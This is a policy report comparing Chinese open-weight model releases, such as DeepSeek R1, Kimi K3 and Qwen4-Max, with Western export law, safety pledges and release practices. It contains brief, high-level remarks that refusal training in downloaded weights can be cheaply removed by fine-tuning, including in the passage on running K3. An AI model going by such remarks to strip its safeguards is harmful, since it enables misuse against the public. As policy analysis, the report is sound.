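# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and Western Export and Release Norms

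## Open weights, nonproliferation and the Western norms

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have released open-weight models close in ability to the best American ones. Most leading American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, instead run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. This matters for security because the skills in programming, biology and chemistry that make a model useful can also help people break into computers or build weapons. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot control who uses those skills.

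Whether Chinese developers follow Western norms on open weights depends on whether "norm" means a law, a promise or a common practice, because Western laws, promises and practices are inconsistent with one another.

### Weights and the range of access

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to a user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, divides an advanced model into training data, code and weights. Many "open" releases leave out the data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The report therefore avoids the term "open source", which implies much fuller access when applied to software. Withholding these parts does little to limit misuse, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately or fine-tune it, which means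 training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, places the ways of releasing a model on a spectrum. At one end, a company keeps the model for its own staff. Further along, it offers the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. At the far end, it publishes the weights, sometimes with data and code. Zhang sees publishing the weights as the important dividing line, after which the developer can no longer tighten its filters, watch for abuse, close an account or switch the whole system off.

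Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone who downloads the file can copy, alter and share it without the developer knowing. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect downloaded copies. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but Özcan and colleagues report that users can remove it by fine-tuning at little cost. Users also sometimes weaken it by accident. Licenses do little to prevent misuse either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

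The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every user at once. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, it switched both models off for every customer worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Neither a developer nor a government can take away an open-weight model already on thousands of private machines, which is what attracts many users to open weights.

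Developers also need to know more about a model before releasing its weights, because the release cannot be reversed. A company that finds a dangerous ability a month after launching a closed model can still restrict access, whereas one that publishes the weights has to rely on the evidence it gathered beforehand. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

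These worries apply to only the few largest open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were roughly 400 times the size of others.

### What nonproliferation means for weapons and for software

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more states, groups or people. For nuclear weapons, it relies mainly on controlling highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make. Few plants can produce them, and inspectors can count them. Governments control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, less strictly through export licenses. A company asks its government for permission before shipping a listed item to certain destinations or customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced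 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the American government's current approach to frontier AI with the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which participating states coordinate their lists of controlled exports.

The nonproliferation comparison works reasonably well for an unpublished model, because its weights sit in a few data centers, where the owner can guard them and a thief can steal them. American officials took this view in a 2025 rule, archived in AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They applied the logic of guarding physical material, but limited the flow of data instead of counting kilograms. Under the rule's security guidelines, approved data-center operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast information could leave through any interface. If an attacker could extract the weights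 through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to narrow that interface to a well-defined API.

Very little of that logic applies once weights are published. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so officials have no stock to count. They also have no shipment to stop at a border and no buyer to vet. If nine developers withhold a capability and a tenth releases it, the nine have only delayed its spread. The value of that delay depends on its length and on what defenders do in the meantime. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because they are physical objects.

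The analogy can also overstate the danger. Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs computers to run it, some skill in directing it and, for a biological or chemical attack, a laboratory and materials. A release should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Özcan and colleagues, who favor tighter conditions on release, conceded in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They added that this absence proved little while the models were improving so quickly.

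### Western law

The nearest the United States has come to a general control on weights was that same 2025 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips. One part created a new entry on the list of controlled items, classification 4E091, for model weights. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes its scope as closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them.)

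A company needed a license to export such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presumptively deny the license if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and eighteen partner countries, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. A standing exception covered recipients from those countries, subject to security conditions. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company produced abroad if it had trained them on computing hardware subject to American controls.

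Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, another law firm's summary, states that BIS did not control models whose weights were freely available to the public. A note to the entry also exempted closed weights if their developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if a Chinese company had published the most advanced open model and matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a license, although that is twice the nominal threshold.

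The drafters had evidently accepted that withholding a closed model from foreigners achieves little once they can download an equivalent. Their solution had the odd side effect that if a Chinese company had trained a model above the threshold on controlled American chips, the rule would have controlled the weights only until the company published them.

The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the responsible under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rescission is usually dated to this announcement, but the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule effective November 19,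 2026, formally repealed it and confirmed that it had never been enforced. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the repeal also deleted classification 4E091 and the regulations' definition of "model weights".

Commerce can still act against a single company, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. That order went further than the 2025 rule by treating use of a model over the internet as an export, whereas the rule's data center guidelines had expressly allowed API access. Like the rule, the order covered only closed models.

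The main federal instrument on release is now Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

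The order does not oblige developers to do any of this. Its section on frontier models also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum interval between that and general release. The Congressional Research Service points to possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

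The order does not mention open weights, but the framework that followed in August apparently does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not published the framework in September, so the public knows its contents only through people briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and it disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. In the same week, officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If these reports are right, the American government reviews closed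 models, which a developer can withdraw after release, but exempts open ones, which nobody can withdraw. The reason may be practical, since the plan relies on staged release and a public download cannot be staged, but a developer could still give officials a month with a model before publishing its weights.

A stricter American law would also face a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless.

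Elsewhere in the West, the law deals mainly with documentation and risk management. The European Union's AI Act applies to both open and closed general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, advises developers of both types of model to adopt core safety measures before release. Since nobody can monitor a downloaded model, the code's guidance for open models emphasizes safeguards before release and warnings to downstream users. Britain then had no specific framework for open-weight models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards available, yet no government has clearly stated when it would impose such restrictions.

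### Pledges

Developers' voluntary commitments are stricter than the law. The most common form is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a company names dangerous abilities and promises precautions if a model acquires them. These policies became standard after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where companies from several countries agreed to publish them. Nearly all set thresholds for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company might have to restrict it to verified users, and if it crosses a high one, the company might not release it publicly at all. Such a policy can rule out publishing a particular model's weights, but the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

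Testing agreements with governments are a second form. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

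It is unclear how far pledges bind companies in practice. Zhang describes the effect of safety policies as largely untested and doubts that the policies would hold under commercial pressure. Meta's example makes it harder to treat Western pledges as a settled standard. The company had a safety framework when it published its Llama 4 models in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the models against it, and Meta had not promised in the framework to publish one.

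Governments have not jointly promised to limit open release. The declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

### What Western companies do

Anthropic keeps its models closed, and in 2026 it withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public because of its cyber abilities and gave it to selected partners instead. OpenAI also keeps its strongest models on its own servers, but in August 2025 it published the weights of a series called gpt-oss. Google publishes weights for its smaller Gemma models and sells access to Gemini, its flagship. The French company Mistral built its reputation on open weights. If there is a common Western practice, it is to keep the best model closed and publish something weaker, though Meta departed from it in 2025 by publishing what was then its most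 advanced series.

The gpt-oss release is the most instructive of these because OpenAI tested beforehand what someone could do with the weights after tampering with them. Zhang recounts that on questions about hands-on laboratory work with biological agents, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. The leading open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well. OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already freely available, and it released the weights.

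One can defend that decision on grounds of marginal risk, since one more model changed little if DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models of similar ability. But every later publisher can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release, so small steps that are each defensible alone add up to a large increase in the capability of freely available models. Zhang adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. In any case, OpenAI's conduct makes it difficult to treat open publication as a specifically Chinese departure from Western practice.

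### Four tests for Chinese developers

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers had no common standard for when or how to publish advanced weights, and that one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Since then, American policy has moved further from prohibiting such releases. Whether Chinese developers follow or ignore Western norms therefore has to be judged separately for each norm, and the table turns the norms into four tests.

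| Test | Question for each developer | Western yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Did the release, or the training behind it, break a law that bound the developer? | US export rules left published weights alone; EU law asks for documentation and risk management |
| Signed pledges | Did the developer sign a commitment, and did it then do what it had signed? | Frontier safety policies with stated thresholds |
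| Pre-release testing | Did anyone look for dangerous abilities before the weights went out, and publish the results? | Government testing agreements; OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss |
| Holding back dangerous capabilities | Did the developer withhold, delay or weaken a model because of what it could do? | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos |

The legal test has little bearing on publication itself, since a Chinese company breaks no American export rule by posting weights online. It matters more for earlier steps, such as how the company obtained its chips, and under Chinese law, which has its own controls on technology exports. The pledge test applies only to companies that made a pledge, though a company that made none may still be careless.

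An open-weight developer needs to do more testing than a closed one to reach the same assurance, because users can train away the model's refusals. Tests of the model as released are weak evidence of how it will behave after that. The relevant evidence comes from trying to fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Holding back, the fourth test, is the closest to nonproliferation in the ordinary sense and the hardest to score from outside. A company may keep its best model closed because it fears misuse or because it wants to sell access, and anyone without the weights cannot tell which. A decision to withhold therefore counts only if the developer gave a safety reason for it or visibly removed a dangerous ability before publishing.

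## How Chinese companies have released their models

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, for which China had no equivalent. Many Chinese laboratories at first built on an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025).

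Alibaba launched the first model in its Qwen line in April 2023. DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason step by step. The model came close enough to the best American models that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock-market history. By the end of 2025, more than a dozen Chinese organizations were publishing powerful models.

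### The release record

The table lists the main releases since R1. Developers state a model's size in parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Developer and model | Launch | Weights published | Parameters | License | Developer's safety test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | Same day | 671 billion | MIT | 12-page report, published later |
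| Alibaba Qwen3 | April 29, 2025 | Same day | 0.6 to 235 billion | Apache 2.0 | None noted |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K2 | July 11, 2025 | Same day | 1 trillion | Modified MIT | Section in technical report, 2.5 weeks later |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | July 28, 2025 | Same day | 355 billion | MIT | None noted |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — | — |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | By July 2026 | — | — | — |
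| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 License | None in launch post or model card |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | About 3 trillion | — | Hacking tests, in launch post |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Withheld | — | None; closed model | — |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | Promised after safety tests | 2.74 trillion | — | Tests under way |

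Licenses became looser as the models improved. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba limited two versions of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. A few months later, both companies published stronger models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which let anyone use, alter and resell them. This suggests that concern about misuse did not drive the companies' choice of license.

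Chinese companies reported safety evaluations inconsistently. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four model families in 2025 and noted safety evaluations for R1 and Kimi K2, but only performance results for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. The safety results for R1 and K2 came out after the weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have run the tests earlier, but outsiders could not examine the results while a release could still be stopped. In October 2026, Moonshot instead described its hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the launch post, twelve days before it published the weights.

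By April 2026, Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models so often that if one had held a model back for a quarter, users would have had several recent alternatives from its competitors. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing hardware, counted five major open-weight releases within three weeks of that month, four of them Chinese: DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, MiniMax's M2.7 and a new Qwen model. Moonshot also published Kimi K2.6 that month. It had followed K2 with K2 Thinking in November 2025, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025), and with K2.5 in January 2026.

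### Kimi K3 and its license

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. For the first eleven days, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the full weights by July 27 and conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It released the weights on schedule, along with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

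Shortly before releasing K3's weights for free, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output to use the model (a token is a word or a piece of one). This was close to what American services charged. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to R1 and K3, contrasts K3's pricing with that of R1, which DeepSeek had sold as a low-priced alternative to American services.

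Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under an MIT license with one added condition: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot kept an equivalent rule for K3 and added a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff are exempt from both rules. Those that build K3 into a specific feature of a product don't need a separate agreement, but the display rule applies if the product is large enough.

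The newsletter Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Anyone may download K3, but nearly any established company that wants to sell access to it has to negotiate with Moonshot, probably over a share of the revenue.

None of these conditions concerns safety. On misuse, the license requires only that users obey applicable laws. It does not specifically forbid cyberattacks or weapons work, and it does not require a company hosting K3 to filter or monitor requests. The payment terms would exempt someone who runs K3 privately to write malicious code, because that counts as internal use.

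The license may still give the American government more power over K3 than it had over earlier Chinese models. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government could not easily prohibit. A contract between an American cloud company and Moonshot, however, is a business transaction, and the Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make such a contract illegal. This power would extend to commercial hosts in the United States but not to someone who already has the model file.

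### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 is too large for any ordinary computer. Moonshot stores most of its parameters in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, all 2.8 trillion would take about 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use more bits. To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to hold nearly all of the model in the fast memory attached to its AI chips.

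K3's design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of these process any one token. Each such layer has 896 experts and uses 16 of them per token, so about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The operator has to keep all the experts loaded because the next token may need different ones.

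vLLM, a project that makes widely used software for running models, published instructions on the day the weights came out. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the simplest setup is one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, and the model "can barely fit" in the Nvidia version. With the slightly older B200, an operator needs sixteen. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out such machines, gives the arithmetic: eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, about 25 gigabytes too few. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for companies serving many customers efficiently.

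Most people can't afford to buy this equipment, but they can afford to rent it. In November 2026 Spheron offered the eight-chip B300 server at $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. That was a spot price, the discounted rate for capacity that the provider can take back. Hyperstack, a competitor, ran K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour. Both companies were advertising their own services, but their figures are close. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that some developers had reported running K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

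At these prices a government, a university, a medium-sized company or an organized criminal group can run K3 privately for as long as it likes. A skilled individual can do so for a day or a week. Fine-tuning the model, for example to remove its refusals, generally takes more memory and expertise than running it, but only one person has to do that and upload the result. Everyone else will use K3 through a website or an API, as they would a closed model. Hosting companies can still filter requests and close accounts, but this control is weak because a customer refused by one host can go to another, and Moonshot's license sets no minimum standard for hosts.

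Smaller models spread much further than large ones. Meinhardt and colleagues note that some Chinese developers publish versions with about a billion parameters, which can run on a phone, alongside flagship models that need a data center. DeepSeek released R1 with a set of smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate its reasoning. GMI Cloud estimates that Qwen3-32B, which fits on a single H100 at $2 an hour, can handle most of the coding and reasoning tasks that business customers run on Kimi K2.6 with eight times as much rented hardware. A large model therefore reaches relatively few people at first, and many more once someone trains a small model on its outputs.

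Hardware requirements may also fall for the largest models. MiniMax designed M4, which is nearly as large as K3, to move much of its working memory from the AI chips to ordinary solid-state drives and to run on Chinese chips from Huawei and T-Head, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

### Closed flagships and delayed weights

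Chinese companies do not release the weights of all their models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 as a rival to the best American models but did not release its weights, Bloomberg reported at the time. Three weeks later it released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Alibaba had released larger models in earlier generations. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, lists a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters as open-weight. With Qwen4, Alibaba has so far released only the smaller model's weights, much as Google releases the weights of Gemma but not Gemini.

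Alibaba probably withheld Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons. It runs China's largest cloud-computing business, and Interconnected reports that it previously offered its most advanced Qwen model only through that cloud, to earn revenue and get customers used to the platform. Withholding Qwen4-Max also prevents people from misusing a private copy. But Alibaba did not present the decision as a precaution, so it fails the test of holding back for safety reasons, and Alibaba could reverse it at any time if its business plan changes.

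Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's after twelve, whereas in 2025 Chinese companies usually published weights on launch day. Moonshot said it delayed K3's weights because it was working with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software so that the model would run properly. The delay also made Moonshot the only seller of K3 for eleven days, a possible commercial motive. Neither reason concerns misuse, although British and American government testers did use the period before the release to examine K3's hacking ability, according to TechInformed.

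K3.1 Pro was different because Moonshot's safety measure was to remove hacking material from the training data before publishing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The delay still kept outsiders from checking Moonshot's figures until the weights were public, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights were public.

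MiniMax went further in December 2026 by making publication depend on its own and a third party's safety evaluations. TechNode reports that the company hopes to finish them within weeks. This is the first delay in the table that a Chinese developer attributed to safety. It may be only a short postponement, depending on what the evaluators find and whether MiniMax would act on a bad result.

### Why companies publish

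Publishing a model that was very expensive to train looks like poor business, and most leading American companies avoid it. Analysts usually attribute Chinese companies' decision to publish to a shortage of computing power, the need to win users abroad, distrust of Chinese-run services, and state encouragement. The evidence for these explanations varies in quality, and little of it comes from the companies themselves.

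A shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation for Moonshot's open release of K3. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot could not, and the license required the larger companies to make a deal with Moonshot. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that American chip controls had limited the capacity of Chinese laboratories and that "they talk about it all the time". He did not think the controls fully explained open release.

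A comparison between companies supports this. DeepSeek and Z.ai also lack large clouds of their own, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and both publish their main models. Alibaba has a large cloud and did not publish Qwen4-Max. If the pattern holds, a Chinese company that acquires enough chips to serve its own customers will have less reason to publish, and looser American chip controls could lead to fewer open releases. But Alibaba had the same cloud in April 2025, when it published all of Qwen3, so computing power cannot be the only factor.

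Moonshot's early history is the clearest evidence that openness attracts users. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company decided to open later ones. American programmers then found the open models useful and inexpensive for coding, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Competition pushed other companies to open their models too. The head of Baidu, a Chinese search company, had been one of the country's most prominent advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

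The strategy has worked, at least by downloads. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that nobody can measure adoption fully, because people run open models on private machines. They also say it is unclear how much money the companies will make from their open models. The companies hope that people who start with a free model will later pay for other products.

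Chinese companies may release their models' weights to gain customers' trust, but the evidence for this motive is mostly analysts' reasoning. A foreign company that refuses to send confidential data to servers controlled by a Chinese company may still be willing to run the same model on its own machines. Chinese customers have similar concerns. By one count from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had integrated local versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Open weights address only some of these concerns. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that outsiders still cannot see what data went into such a model, and advised organizations to be cautious.

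The Chinese state has encouraged open-source AI for years. Its 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source collaboration, and a 2025 policy document suggested that universities count open-source contributions when they assess researchers. President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. On July 18, the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) praised K3 as the world's largest open-source model. K3 became available to download nine days later.

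The Chinese government encourages open release but does not appear to require it. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before V3 made it famous, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only afterwards. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the state has mostly created favorable conditions instead of paying companies to publish, although some local governments now offer money for open-source work. State policy also cannot explain why Alibaba withheld its flagship while Moonshot published, since both operate under the same government. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that official support might not last, and that a serious AI incident could lead Beijing to restrict open release quickly.

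In a larger study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how Chinese developers respond to American restrictions. They counted how often people "forked" projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Forking a project means copying it into one's own account, usually to modify it. They compared these counts in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

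After these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among developers whom the researchers linked to China, and by 0.012 among those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that restrictions make open, locally run AI more attractive to the people they affect.

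The weakest part of the study is how it identifies a developer's country. It had no location data, so it used the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. That gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If the clock was set to universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes most of the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek's release of its popular V3 model on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four policy changes, could also have increased forking on its own.

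Forking also measures what programmers do with open software, while companies decide whether to publish weights. The study supports the idea that American restrictions increased Chinese demand for open models, which would make publishing more rewarding for a company like DeepSeek, but it does not show that any company published a model because of the restrictions. The behavior of individual companies is better evidence of their motives. It suggests that they publish a model when doing so brings them users or computing power they lack, and keep it closed when they can sell it themselves.

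## International commitments by Chinese companies and Beijing

Chinese companies publish weights mostly for business reasons, but some have also promised limits on what they will release. Britain and South Korea organized one set of promises around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance organized another that December. Z.ai, MiniMax and the Beijing startup 01.AI signed both. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the Chinese one, and Moonshot AI is not listed as a signatory of either.

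### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that more Chinese signatures at the next summit, in Paris, could help build an informal international consensus. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, three days before the Paris summit opened, when the British government updated its list of signatories. In a parallel statement at the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would develop shared risk thresholds for advanced AI, but the Chinese government did not join them, according to the law firm Freshfields.

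In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, each company promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, give specific examples, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If no precaution can do that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack its models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

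Each signatory chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. The commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer a few months behind the best American model could argue that they don't apply to its model, although a freely downloadable model can be dangerous without being the best.

None of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, appears to have published the framework it promised. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, an American organization that tests AI models, names all three among the companies that had not, along with the French company Mistral and two others. The evidence is firmest for Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, also lists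 Z.ai's framework as unpublished. The institute's earlier *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed it as published, but the later finding agrees with METR's. For MiniMax and 01.AI, the only evidence is METR's list, which is undated, so either may have published a framework since.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-4.5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 after the February 2025 deadline, without a public threshold to judge them against. It clearly failed the pledge test, though Mistral failed it in the same way. In December 2026, MiniMax decided to hold back M4's weights pending safety evaluations, which is closer to what it promised at Seoul.

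### The Industry Alliance commitments

Far more Chinese companies signed the pledge from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also on the list, but the English translation calls them "DeepQuest" and "Xiyu".

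| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework owed under Seoul | Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | Unpublished as of June 2026 | Signed |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Unpublished on METR's undated list | Signed |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Unpublished on METR's undated list | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None owed | Signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | None owed | Signed |
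| Moonshot AI | Not listed | None owed | Not among first signatories |

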